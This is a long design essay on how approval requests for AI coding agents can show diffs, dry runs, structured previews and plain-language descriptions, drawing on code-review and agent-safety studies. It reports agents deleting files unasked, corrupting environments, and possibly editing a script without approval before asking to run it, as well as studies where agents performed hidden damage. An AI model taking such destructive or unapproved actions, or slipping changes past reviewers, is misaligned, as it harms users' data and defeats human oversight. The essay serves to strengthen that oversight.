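The three `vendor/` directories come first because they are the most likely reason to refuse. The list can go out of date before the person answers, so the harness should check it again before running the command, and ask again if it has changed. If a variable holds a password or key, the harness should show the variable's name and hide its value.

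Some parts of a command can't be resolved safely before it runs. To learn what `$(...)` stands for, the harness has to run the inner command, which might change something. The data in a pipe doesn't exist until the first program has run. The request should mark these parts as unknown unless a dry run can fill them in.

Marking the destructive parts, as the "Deletes" line does, helps reviewers who skim, but any list of dangerous words will be incomplete. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent can delete files with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands. shmulc cites research on 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. Depending on the operation, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists missed at least one command that could perform it. A command without a warning mark therefore shouldn't look as if it has passed a safety check. Reviewers also need more than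 a mark. A red highlight on `rm -rf dist/` might just persuade more people to refuse a harmless clean-up, while the resolved path would help them see that it is harmless.

When a command calls a script, the request should include the script's contents. For `npm run analyze`, it should show the line from `package.json` directly under the command. Most players of the game seem to have missed that line when it appeared in a log further up. If the script calls another script, the reviewer needs that one too. This doesn't work for compiled programs, which have no readable text, or for scripts too long to read during an approval.

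The request should also show whether the agent has changed the script during the session. A commenter quoted by scalex.dev points out that an agent may be able to edit `package.json` without approval and then ask to run `npm run build`, a command that looks the same as it did before the edit. Before such a script runs, the reviewer should see the lines the agent changed, since those matter most.

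## Showing a code diff

When an agent wants to edit a script or other text file, the approval request usually shows the edit as a diff. A diff comes close to showing the edit's effect on the file as well as its mechanics, because the file will contain exactly those lines if the user approves. It doesn't show what the lines will do when someone runs them. Developers who inspect diffs also report taking more care over some other approvals, though this is only a correlation.

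### How a program computes a diff

To make a line diff, a program compares two versions of a file and looks for their longest common subsequence, the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It marks all other lines in the old version as removed and all other lines in the new version as added. If the old file has the lines A, B, C, D and the new one has A, C, X, D, the longest common subsequence is A, C, D, so the diff removes B and adds X.

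The textbook method fills in a table. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* old lines and the first *j* new lines, with *L* = 0 if either number is zero. Then

*L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1, if old line *i* and new line *j* are identical

*L*(*i*, *j*) = the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1), if they differ

If the old file has *m* lines and the new one has *n*, the diff shows *m* − *L*(*m*, *n*) removed lines and *n* − *L*(*m*, *n*) added lines, where *L*(*m*, *n*) is the length of the longest sequence of lines that appears in both files in the same order, possibly with other lines in between. Git's default method, which Eugene Myers published in 1986, is faster and also aims for the fewest changed lines.

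The program then groups nearby changes into hunks. Each hunk starts with a header that gives line numbers, and includes a few unchanged lines around the change, called context lines. Git shows three on each side unless the user asks for more.

The shortest diff isn't always the easiest to read. If an agent moves a function to another part of the file, the diff shows a deletion in one place and an addition in another, and the reviewer has to work out whether the two blocks are the same. If the agent changes the indentation of 50 lines, all 50 appear as removed and added. Many tools can hide changes in spacing, but hiding them is risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to an `if`.

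Syntax-aware tools such as GumTree and Difftastic compare the structure of the code instead of its lines. They parse each version into a tree of functions, statements and expressions, then match the parts of the two trees. They can therefore ignore line breaks that don't affect the program, and some can report that a block has moved. However, they need a parser for each language, and they compare only the versions they receive. The review experiments below didn't test these tools, so they don't show whether the tools help reviewers catch more errors.

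### One changed line, and a file nobody sees

Suppose an online shop also rents out equipment. Its rental page shows a negative number of days when a customer enters the two dates in the wrong order, and the owner asks an agent to fix this. The agent proposes the following edit:

```
--- a/shared/dates.py
+++ b/shared/dates.py
@@ -8,7 +8,7 @@
 from datetime import date
 
 def days_between(start, end):
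-    return (end - start).days
+    return abs((end - start).days)
 
 def is_weekend(day):
     return day.weekday() >= 5
```

The `abs` function removes a minus sign, so the rental page will now show the right number. The edit is small and does what the owner asked. But another file, `jobs/clean_coupons.py`, uses the same function:

```
for coupon in all_coupons():
    if days_between(coupon.expires, date.today()) > 30:
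        coupon.delete()
```

This job deletes coupons that expired more than 30 days ago. For a coupon that expires in 60 days, `days_between` used to return −60, so the job kept it. After the edit, `days_between` returns 60, so the job deletes the coupon even though customers could still use it.

The agent didn't change `clean_coupons.py`, so the file doesn't appear in the diff. More context lines wouldn't help, because they come from the same file as the change. A syntax-aware diff would show the new call to `abs` more neatly, but it would also leave out `clean_coupons.py`.

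### Actions with an empty diff

The harness needs the old and new versions of a file to show a diff before an action. It has both for an ordinary edit, because the agent supplies the new text. With a shell command, the new version usually doesn't exist until the command has run.

A diff leaves out much of an action's effect. It can show a line that removes the phone-number column from a database, but not how many customers have a phone number stored there. It can show code that sends data to a server, but not what data the program will send or what the server will do with it. If the agent sends an email itself, the diff may not show it, because sending an email doesn't require changing any file in the project.

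Git's ordinary diff also leaves out files that Git doesn't track, so a file that the agent has just created won't appear in `git diff` until somebody adds it. In the disk-space example, the project configures Git to ignore every directory named `dist`, a common setting for build output that also covers the three under `vendor/`. `git status` and `git diff` therefore print the same thing before and after the command deletes 2.1 GB, and a product that relied on them to summarise the command would report no change. `git status --ignored` would list the directories beforehand, but it wouldn't show that somebody had edited files in them.

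Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, observed 19 Microsoft developers who used Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. The developers could reject or undo the agent's edits, but its terminal commands could make permanent changes. One developer was reading a test log when the agent deleted it by running new tests that nobody had asked for. Another had to abandon an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the development environment.

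### What 19 developers did with an agent's diffs

In the same Cursor sessions, the developers could follow the agent's steps live, read its explanation afterwards, or review the diff of its proposed changes in the editor. Kumar and colleagues coded the recordings of the sessions, which covered 269 prompts. When a response included code changes, the developers followed the agent live 95% of the time, reviewed the diff 67% of the time and read the explanation 31% of the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, they ranked detailed explanations as the least important of the agent's features.

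The developers rejected only 10% of the code changes. But 52% of the prompts that asked for code asked the agent to improve something it had already written, so the developers were evidently accepting a lot of code they didn't consider finished. This is sensible for edits, since a later edit can repair an earlier one. Carrying the habit over to a command that deletes files would be a mistake, even though the "accept" button may look the same.

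The developers who split an issue into steps and gave the agent one step at a time resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Working in steps may have helped by keeping each diff small. However, the developers chose their own method, and those who worked in steps also read more of the existing code and gave the agent more of their own knowledge, which could explain the difference instead.

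These results apply only so far, because most of the developers were new to Cursor, they knew they were being watched, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later models surpassed long ago. Their inexperience with Cursor may explain why they followed the agent so closely, when the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. Inexperience is less likely to explain why they preferred diffs to explanations, since the three who had used Cursor before read even fewer explanations than the rest.

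### How much to show at once

Experiments on code review, in which one developer checks another's changes, give firmer evidence about how the size of a change affects error detection. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed three changes from a real text editor, to which the researchers had added defects. The small change had 31 visible lines in 2 files, and the two larger ones had 233 and 490 lines in 7 files each. On average, the reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones.

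Some defects were harder to find than others, so the fairest comparison uses one kind that appeared in both small and larger changes, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change, but 32% to 40% of the time in the larger change that contained two such swaps. Tiredness explains little of the drop, since people who got that change last did about as well as those who got it earlier. Reviewers may have been overloaded or may have put less effort into each line, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

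A swapped argument is a delocalized defect, which people can find only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. In this case, participants had to compare the call with the function's definition. Of the participants, 45 also took a working memory test that involved remembering letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24), but scores had almost no relationship with finding other defects. The coupon problem is also delocalized, and is probably harder to find than the experiment's swapped arguments, where the call and the definition were both in the diff.

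This suggests that a harness should break a large change into several requests, though an experiment that did so found a smaller benefit than one might expect. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 changed lines from a Java game. The change combined a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code and contained three planted defects. Half the participants received the whole change at once, and half received the two parts separately.

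| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms is statistically significant, and it is based on seven comments. If the difference is real, splitting changes could raise the legitimate approval rate, since a false alarm gives reviewers a reason to refuse a good change, but this experiment provides no evidence that splitting lowers the unsafe approval rate. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Baum and colleagues compared small changes with large ones, whereas di Biase and colleagues divided the same fairly small change in two, and their reviewers still had to read all of it.

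Splitting a change also causes problems in approval requests that it doesn't cause in ordinary code review. It produces more requests, and Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had answered many prompts. It can also separate two edits that are harmful only in combination. A reasonable but untested rule is to split a change where the reviewer might want to approve one part and refuse another. An agent that proposes to fix the rental page and change the shop's payment settings should ask about them separately. It should ask about two edits together if one makes sense only because of the other.

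### Which file comes first

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. Slides from Never Work in Theory (2022), a series of talks on software research, report an earlier finding that reviewers began with the first file listed in more than half of reviews. In almost 40% of their moves between parts of the change, they went to the next file in the list.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the order of files in a diff affects which defects people find. In the experiment, 106 people reviewed a change of five short Java files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. They were randomly assigned to see the files in that order or the reverse. One defect was an overlooked corner case in which the code gave a discount only from membership level 3, although the documentation promised it from level 2. The other was a missing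 `break`, which made the program add a second shipping charge for one country.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The result for the corner case is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for the missing `break` could easily be. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't, so this is not the same as a 64% lower chance. The first file was also on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. Yet more than 70% of participants thought the file's position had made no difference to them, so a designer can't count on reviewers to correct for it.

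A much larger study of real projects offers weak support for the same conclusion. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The positions weren't randomly assigned, and only a very large pull request has a thirtieth file, so size could account for some of the difference. The study also found that each additional file lowered the odds that reviewers would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes. Very small ones had a higher rate, which is a reason not to assume that smaller is always safer, though a tiny pull request may often be a hurried repair to code that already causes trouble.

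So position matters for at least some defects, but it is less clear which order is best. Baum and colleagues compared an order that kept related parts of a change together with one that scattered them. In one comparison, both orders kept each file in one piece, and the 18 reviewers who saw both found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with related parts together and 5.5 with them scattered. With so few reviewers, that difference could be chance. In a second comparison, which also allowed the parts of a file to be separated, the averages were nearly equal. Participants tended to find the scattered order more complicated.

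Other proposals order files by size or risk. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked on GitHub for signs that reviewers use alternatives such as putting the largest diff first. That rule would work poorly for the coupon problem, since a one-line edit would end up at the bottom. Fregnan and colleagues suggest putting the most problematic files first, which fits their results but assumes that the tool can identify those files. A wrong guess about risk may move a dangerous edit down the list and make it harder to spot. For an approval request, a cautious choice is to begin with edits that affect data, permissions or shared code, keep related edits next to them, and say how many files follow.

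### Folding generated code

Programs generate some of the files in a diff. A lock file, for instance, records the exact version of every package a project uses, and a small update can change thousands of its lines. Folding such a file to one line leaves reviewers more attention for the code the agent wrote. The evidence on size gives this some indirect support, but none of these experiments tested it.

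Folding generated files is risky because tools usually recognise them by name. In the disk-space example, a rule that folds everything under `dist` would hide the hand-edited files under `vendor/` if they appeared in a diff. It is safer for the harness to regenerate the file in an isolated copy of the project and fold it only if the result matches. If the harness can't regenerate the file, the folded line should give the file's name and the number of changed lines, without calling the contents safe. A lock file also deserves a closer look if a package's download address has changed.

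### Callers, tests and the user's instruction

The coupon problem would be much easier to see if the request listed the other places that use `days_between`:

```
Changed function:  days_between   (shared/dates.py)
Also used in:      pages/rental.py:41         shows the length of a rental
                   jobs/clean_coupons.py:12   deletes coupons if result > 30
```

These other places are called callers, and many code editors can find them automatically. The results on delocalized defects suggest that showing callers would help, because the reviewer would no longer have to remember or search for the related code, but no experiment here tested this. The editor's list can be incomplete, since some languages let a program choose which function to call while it runs. If a function has hundreds of callers, the request should start with those that delete, send or pay for something.

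Test results show what happened when the code ran, which a diff doesn't, but they can also make reviewers too confident. The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. In the coupon example, every test of the rental page would pass, and so would the tests of the coupon job if none of them included a coupon that was still valid. A line such as "48 tests passed" should therefore come with the names of the changed functions that the tests ran, any callers they missed, and whether the agent added, edited or removed any tests. None of the experiments compared diffs with and without test results, so the effect of test results on approvals is unknown.

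If the request reminds people that an AI wrote the code, they may spend longer reviewing it without being more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as written by a language model, and different participants saw the label on different passages. People looked at a passage for longer when it was labelled, by up to 60%, or about 15 seconds, for the most complex one. The length of their eye movements hardly changed, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure whether people found them, so it isn't clear whether the extra time was useful.

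The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, which seems more promising. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as background, while others compared it with the code to check that they matched. An approval request can allow the same comparison by showing the user's instruction next to the diff. For the coupon problem, though, the reviewer could only use the instruction to confirm that the agent had fixed the rental page as asked, and would still need the list of callers to find the damage.

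## Showing a structured preview or a dry run

A list of callers would show the shop owner that the date edit affects the coupon job, but not which coupons the job would then delete. To find out, somebody has to do a dry run, which runs the job against the real data without letting the deletions take effect. A structured preview can show the result, but many previews only copy the contents of the tool call into labelled fields. These previews can look much the same on screen but give the reviewer less information.

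Suppose an agent wants to share a spreadsheet with a mailing list:

```
Copied from the call          Looked up before asking
Tool:       share_file        People who gain access:   212
File:       budget.xlsx       Outside the company:      9
Recipient:  sales-all         Salaries in the file:     yes, on sheet 3
```

The fields on the left restate the call. They are accurate if the harness fills them in itself, but a reviewer who doesn't know who is on `sales-all` can't judge the action from them. The fields on the right predict the call's effects. To produce them, the harness had to look up the list's members and open the file.

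Restating a tool call's fields still seems to help people judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 20 volunteers a short description of each proposed action, and gave another 20 the exact arguments of the tool call as well. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw the arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe proposals, compared with 55.0% for those who saw only the description. Approval of legitimate proposals hardly differed (90.0% against 91.7%). Those who saw the arguments also scored higher on comprehension (67.9% against 57.1%), but took a median of 23 seconds per decision instead of 16. With so few people per format, chance could explain some of these differences, and the researchers report no statistical test of this comparison.

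### Ways to obtain the effects

Many command-line programs have a dry-run option. `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete, and `rsync -av --dry-run` lists the files that `rsync` would copy. The same program produces the preview and performs the action, so both follow the same settings and ignore rules.

Each program's developers decide what its dry run covers. `make -n` prints most commands instead of running them, but still runs any line that the Makefile marks with a `+`. A harness also can't get a dry run by adding `-n` to every command, because `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips some of the project's automatic checks. The harness therefore needs a hand-checked list of programs and their dry-run options. Some programs, including `rm`, have no dry-run option.

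Tools that manage cloud infrastructure produce a more detailed preview. Terraform, for instance, sets up servers and databases from text files. Its `plan` command compares those files with what currently exists and lists what it would add, change or destroy. A shortened plan might look like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement
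    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A diff of this edit would show one word changed, from `false` to `true`, and it would look like a security improvement. The plan shows that Terraform would make this change by destroying the orders database and creating a new one. It doesn't show how many orders the old database holds or whether anyone has a backup.

For changes to data, the harness can use a database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. It starts a transaction, runs the agent's statement, records the result and rolls everything back. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the following lines do what the coupon job would do after the edit, and then undo it:

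```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM coupons
  WHERE abs(current_date - expires) > 30
  RETURNING code, expires;
ROLLBACK;
```

The `RETURNING` line prints every coupon that the statement deletes. An owner who sees expiry dates two months in the future would probably notice the problem, which neither the diff nor the tests of the rental page revealed. But a rolled-back transaction can still have side effects. While it is open, other users may have to wait for the rows it has locked, and if the database contacts an outside service when a row changes, the rollback won't undo that. Some databases, such as MySQL, also make most changes to a table's structure permanent immediately. It is safer to run such a test on a recent copy of the database.

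For files, the harness can use copy-on-write storage. The command runs as if on the ordinary disk, but the system saves every change separately and leaves the originals alone. The harness then compares the changed files with the originals. This works even for a compiled program that has no dry-run option, because the harness records what the program did to the files. Linux includes one such system, OverlayFS, which some developers already use for agents. Zhong and colleagues point out that OverlayFS has to copy a whole file to rename it, and that it combines the effects of all the commands in one layer, which makes it hard to undo only one of them.

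Clicks in a graphical interface are harder to preview. The agent's call may contain only a position on the screen, so a harness can take a screenshot and draw a box around the button at that position. The reviewer can then see that the agent will click "Purchase", but not what the shop will charge, because the box only restates the position in the call.

Some researchers use a model to predict the result of an action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that uses a model to predict the page after a click on "Purchase", and revises its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge. *SafePred* (2026) uses a model to predict every visible change that an action will cause, along with possible later effects, but for an automatic safeguard rather than a human reviewer. A predicted page is a guess, unlike the output of a rolled-back transaction. If a harness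 shows a predicted page to a reviewer, it should label it as a prediction and take facts such as the price from the live page.

### A dry run of the disk-space command

In the disk-space example, the harness can get a dry run by replacing the deletion with `-print`:

```
find . -type d -name dist -prune -print
```

The harness can take the 14 paths from this command, measure each directory with `du`, and use `git ls-files` to check whether Git has a copy. Git has no copy of any of the 14, so the Git check doesn't separate the dangerous deletions from the harmless ones here.

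To find out which directories the build tools can recreate, the harness has to run them. It can copy the tracked files to an empty folder, run the build there in isolation, and compare the result with the original. The copy ends up with 11 `dist` directories that match the originals and none under `vendor/`. The resulting preview could look like this:

| Directory | Size | Copy in Git | Recreated by a test build | If deleted |
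|---|---|---|---|---|
| `vendor/charts/dist` | 40 MB | No | No | No other copy found |
| `vendor/editor/dist` | 25 MB | No | No | No other copy found |
| `vendor/maps/dist` | 85 MB | No | No | No other copy found |
| 11 others: 3 under `apps/`, 8 under `packages/` | 1.95 GB | No | Yes, all 11 | The build recreates them |

The last column reads "no other copy found" because a backup could exist where the harness can't check, such as on an external drive. The reviewer can see that deleting these three directories would be a mistake even without knowing about the hand edits.

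The table also shows that deleting only the 11 directories would free 1.95 GB of the 2.1 GB, so the reviewer can refuse the command and ask the agent to leave out `vendor/`. A reviewer who sees only the original command can't tell that this would still free most of the space.

This preview takes much more work than showing the raw command. A test build may take several minutes and runs the project's own code, so the harness should run one only in isolation, and only when the action would delete or overwrite something that has no known copy. Builds also don't always produce identical files, since some write the current date into their output. If the comparison fails for that reason, the harness should report a mismatch and let the reviewer inspect it, though this may sometimes cause a needless refusal.

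### Running the command first and asking afterwards

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files, also built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent run commands without asking the user about each one. The user instead reviews the actual changes before they become permanent.

YoloFS keeps new and changed files in a separate store. When a command deletes a file, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk. A map in memory records, for each affected path, whether its current contents are in the store, somewhere else on the disk, or gone. After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, modified or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user sees the net changes and can commit them, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent can't commit them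 itself.

Reading a secret needs different treatment because nobody can reverse it, so YoloFS pauses a command when it tries to open a file that the user's rules don't cover, and asks the user about that file. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a project, in a project with a malicious package. The build starts without a request, and the user gets one when the package tries to read the private key in `~/.ssh/id_rsa`.

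To test the design, they wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code style check, also deletes or overwrites files it shouldn't. Some tasks put the harmful step in a readable script, and others hid it behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. A second set of 112 tasks consisted of single file operations with no harmful step. The table compares Claude Code with YoloFS, Claude Code without it, and three other agents.

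| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | Requests per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8, left it for the user to review in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
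| Gemini CLI | Did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

In the eight successes, the list of changed files was usually enough to alert the agent. When a style checker deleted two files, for instance, Claude found that unusual for such a tool and returned to the earlier snapshot. Codex's 11 requests are harder to count as successes because they showed the command but not its hidden effects, and Zhong and colleagues don't assume that a user would have refused.

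No people took part in this evaluation; a script answered every request, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results therefore show that an agent can often spot damage in a list of changes, but not that a person would. That gap matters for the three tasks left to the user. In one, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and Claude judged the new contents safe and expected, as a tired reviewer might well do. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short.

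In the disk-space example, the agent could run its original command under YoloFS without losing anything. The review would include the deleted files even though Git ignores them. But it would show 14 deletions without showing which files nobody could recreate, so the reviewer would still need the table above. The deletions also wouldn't free any disk space until the user committed them.

YoloFS covers only files, so if an agent changes a customer record on a remote server, discarding the staged files doesn't undo that change. *Planarian* (2026) argues that recovery from an agent's mistakes has to cover both local and remote state and keep the two consistent. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding a task's local changes and its pending outside effects together, so that the whole task can be checked before anything irreversible happens. A reviewer handling an approval request could then see the edited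 files and the unsent email side by side.

### Judging code and queries by their results

Experiments with AI-written code and database queries provide the closest evidence on whether people make better decisions when they see results. Participants had to notice when something was wrong, though they weren't approving an agent's actions.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues asked 17 people, mostly students, to choose among AI-written Python suggestions. Eight of them used an editor that displayed the value of each variable next to the code as it ran. The other nine had to run the code and print the values themselves. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and all five suggestions were wrong. Three people without the live display failed to notice that the code they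 submitted ignored the tie rule. One of them had relied on a comment saying that the code handled ties. In another task, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. Nobody with the live display had either problem.

Even if the display made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in either task about one time in five. The recordings are more informative because they show how people found the tie problem. Five of the eight people with the display found it by seeing two pairs of letters with the same count, while only one person without the display found it that way. They could see the tie only because the test text happened to contain one. A preview of the coupon job has the same limit, because the edited job would behave correctly on a database where every coupon has already expired.

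Two studies of database queries had more participants, but they also let people correct a query by editing its explanation, so their scores combine noticing an error with repairing it. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used fixed rules to translate each part of a query in SQL, the usual database language, into a sentence. In the same amount of time, 24 people completed almost twice as many tasks correctly with it as with one rival tool and almost four times as many as with another. *SQLucid* (2024) also showed the intermediate result of each step on the real data and used highlighting to link words in the explanation to the matching tables. With it, 30 people got 85% of their completed tasks right, compared with 67% and 56% with the two rival tools.

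A smaller experiment with eight people tested what *SQLucid*'s intermediate results and highlighting add to the text explanation. With the text explanation alone, participants completed an average of 4.9 of 8 tasks and got 81.6% of those right. With the added features, they completed 6.4 and got 84.3% right. They were clearly faster and felt more confident, but the gain in accuracy is too small to mean much with eight people. In an approval request, making reviewers more confident without making them more accurate could do harm, because they may stop looking for errors sooner.

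An earlier study, *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022), asked people to find errors in SQL queries with the help of small example databases. It doesn't establish whether the examples helped, because the researchers dropped the version without them. Including that version made the survey so long and difficult that people were reluctant to take part. The researchers' preliminary results favoured the examples.

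More recent work shows how people without technical training manage when they see no data. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed 10 marketing and sales professionals prose explanations of AI-written analyses and warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes. The participants caught none of the flaws consistently. Some asked for concrete data or charts, and one objected to having to "just trust the results".

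A second survey by Virk and Liu suggests that layout matters too. One analysis should have covered prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the 10 people who read it as ordinary prose noticed the gap, compared with eight of the nine who saw it as separate steps. When Virk and Liu added two alternative methods to each step, only four of nine noticed. The groups are tiny, and the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about adding material to a preview just because it is relevant.

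People who know the technology seem to look at evidence when a task is hard. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared people who knew SQL and had a language model write their queries with people who wrote queries themselves. Those using the model looked up the structure of the tables less often on easy tasks, but just as often on hard ones. A preview for such users can reasonably leave some detail one click away, provided that the request doesn't make a hard case look easy.

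### How a preview can mislead

A preview may be out of date by the time the reviewer answers, which could be an hour after the harness made it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, and found that 56 contained a point where something could change between an agent's check and the action that relied on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents. If an advertisement loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down, a click at the approved position may land on a different button.

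Checking again just before acting works only if the check and the action are a single step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) scripted 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or deleting a stored file, and had a second program change the data at the worst possible moment. A program that checked and then wrote in a separate step made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same as a program that didn't check. When the database did the check as part of the write, none of these unsafe changes went through. The 45.5% figure depends on how many harmful changes the researchers scripted, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

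They also compared ways of deciding whether a change matters. Suppose an agent wants to release a dataset that has passed validation. Before it acts, somebody adds a note to the audit log, or the data fails a new validation. Both events change the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. When nothing important had changed, checking the version number still stopped the action in 80% of cases, while checking the specific conditions for a safe release stopped it in none.

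This suggests that a harness should repeat an approval request only when a fact behind the decision has changed, since repeating it after every change would produce many needless requests. In the disk-space example, the harness should delete the 11 paths the reviewer approved instead of running `find` again, which might match a new directory. It should also confirm that no file inside them has changed since the test build. To be safer still, it could move the directories to a holding folder and delete them a few days later, but the user would have to wait for the disk space.

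A dry run can't show some effects, such as how a customer will react to an email, and many online services offer no way to try a request without carrying it out. The preview should mark such effects as unknown, because people can easily take a blank field to mean "no effect". In Hossain and colleagues' system, the program that checks actions returns "allowed", "violation" or, whenever its record of earlier steps is incomplete, "unknown".

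A preview can also leave out a fact because nobody designed a field for it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send `report.csv`. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. A field for the file's origin would have revealed this. An automatic check tested by Zheng and colleagues had the same weakness. When they added five dangers that its conditions didn't cover, it missed all five. A request should therefore always give access to the raw command or call, and designers should add fields as they discover new kinds of failure.

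Finally, a complete preview may be too long to read. When Zhong and colleagues built the Linux kernel in one of their speed tests, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit, too many for anyone to check. Even much shorter displays can be too much. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) asked for fewer panels and for colour-coded highlights, and the new interface made them more confident when they were wrong.

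The harness can shorten a list by grouping entries, but only if it has checked that they are alike in the way that matters. The 11 directories in the disk-space table can share a row because a test build recreated all of them. If the harness had grouped all 14 by name, the preview would have had a single row, "14 `dist` directories, 2.1 GB", and the reader would not have seen that three of them were under `vendor/`.

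## Describing the action in plain language

To understand even a short preview, a reviewer has to know what a `dist` directory is and why it matters that Git has no copy of it. A plain-language description requires less knowledge, and for someone who can't read a shell command, it may be the only part of the request they can understand. Designers therefore need to know how a harness can produce these descriptions and how they tend to go wrong.

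### Fixed templates

A template is a sentence, such as "Move {file} to {folder}", with gaps that the harness fills from the tool call. Templates suit tools with a few fixed inputs. The same call always produces the same sentence, so a developer can check every template before release.

A template leaves out whatever its author didn't plan for. If the folder already contains a file with the same name, the move may replace that file, but the template still produces the same sentence. A badly worded template also misleads every user until somebody rewrites it. In September 2026, Anthropic reworded a Claude Code approval option for the `.claude` settings folder to state what it actually allows, which is editing files in that folder for the rest of the session.

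Text inserted into a template can also mislead people. If a file is named `old logs (safe to delete)`, the template "Delete {file}" produces "Delete old logs (safe to delete)", which looks like reassurance from the product. Putting the inserted text in quotation marks or a different typeface makes this misreading less likely.

Templates can't cover much of the shell. *NL2Bash* counted more than 250 utilities available to Bash users in 2018, and outside developers regularly added more. Its dataset covers 135 of them.

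### Parsers that explain each part

A parser splits a command into parts, much as the shell does, and looks up each part in the program's manual. The website explainshell works this way. The wording comes from the manual, so the parser won't describe an option that doesn't exist.

However, a manual explains options one at a time, and the danger often comes from how they combine. *RACONTEUR* includes two similar-looking commands that both open a network connection and redirect data through it. One checks whether a server is healthy, while the other connects a shell to a remote computer, which lets somebody there control the machine. Part-by-part explanations of the two commands would look similar. In the disk-space example, the manual's entry for `-prune` could reinforce the mistaken idea that the command skips the `dist` directories.

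A parser can also pick the wrong entry, because an option's meaning may depend on the options used with it. `ps -ef` lists every running process. In `ps aux -e`, `-e` can make `ps` print the processes' environment variables, which sometimes include passwords or keys. Anthropic's Claude Code requires approval for the second command but not the first, though earlier versions did not check for that form.

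*The Command Line GUIde* (2025) shows that coverage can be uneven even for popular programs. A language model read the manuals of the 20 most common commands in *NL2Bash* and wrote a grammar for each, from which another program built a graphical interface. Six of the grammars parsed a smaller share of the test commands than the rest. The grammar for `tail`, which prints the end of a file, parsed commands well enough but confused options with ordinary arguments such as file names, so the interface wouldn't accept both at once. Successful parsing therefore doesn't prove that the labels are right. The researchers also removed redirections before the test, though a redirection can be the part of a command that overwrites a file.

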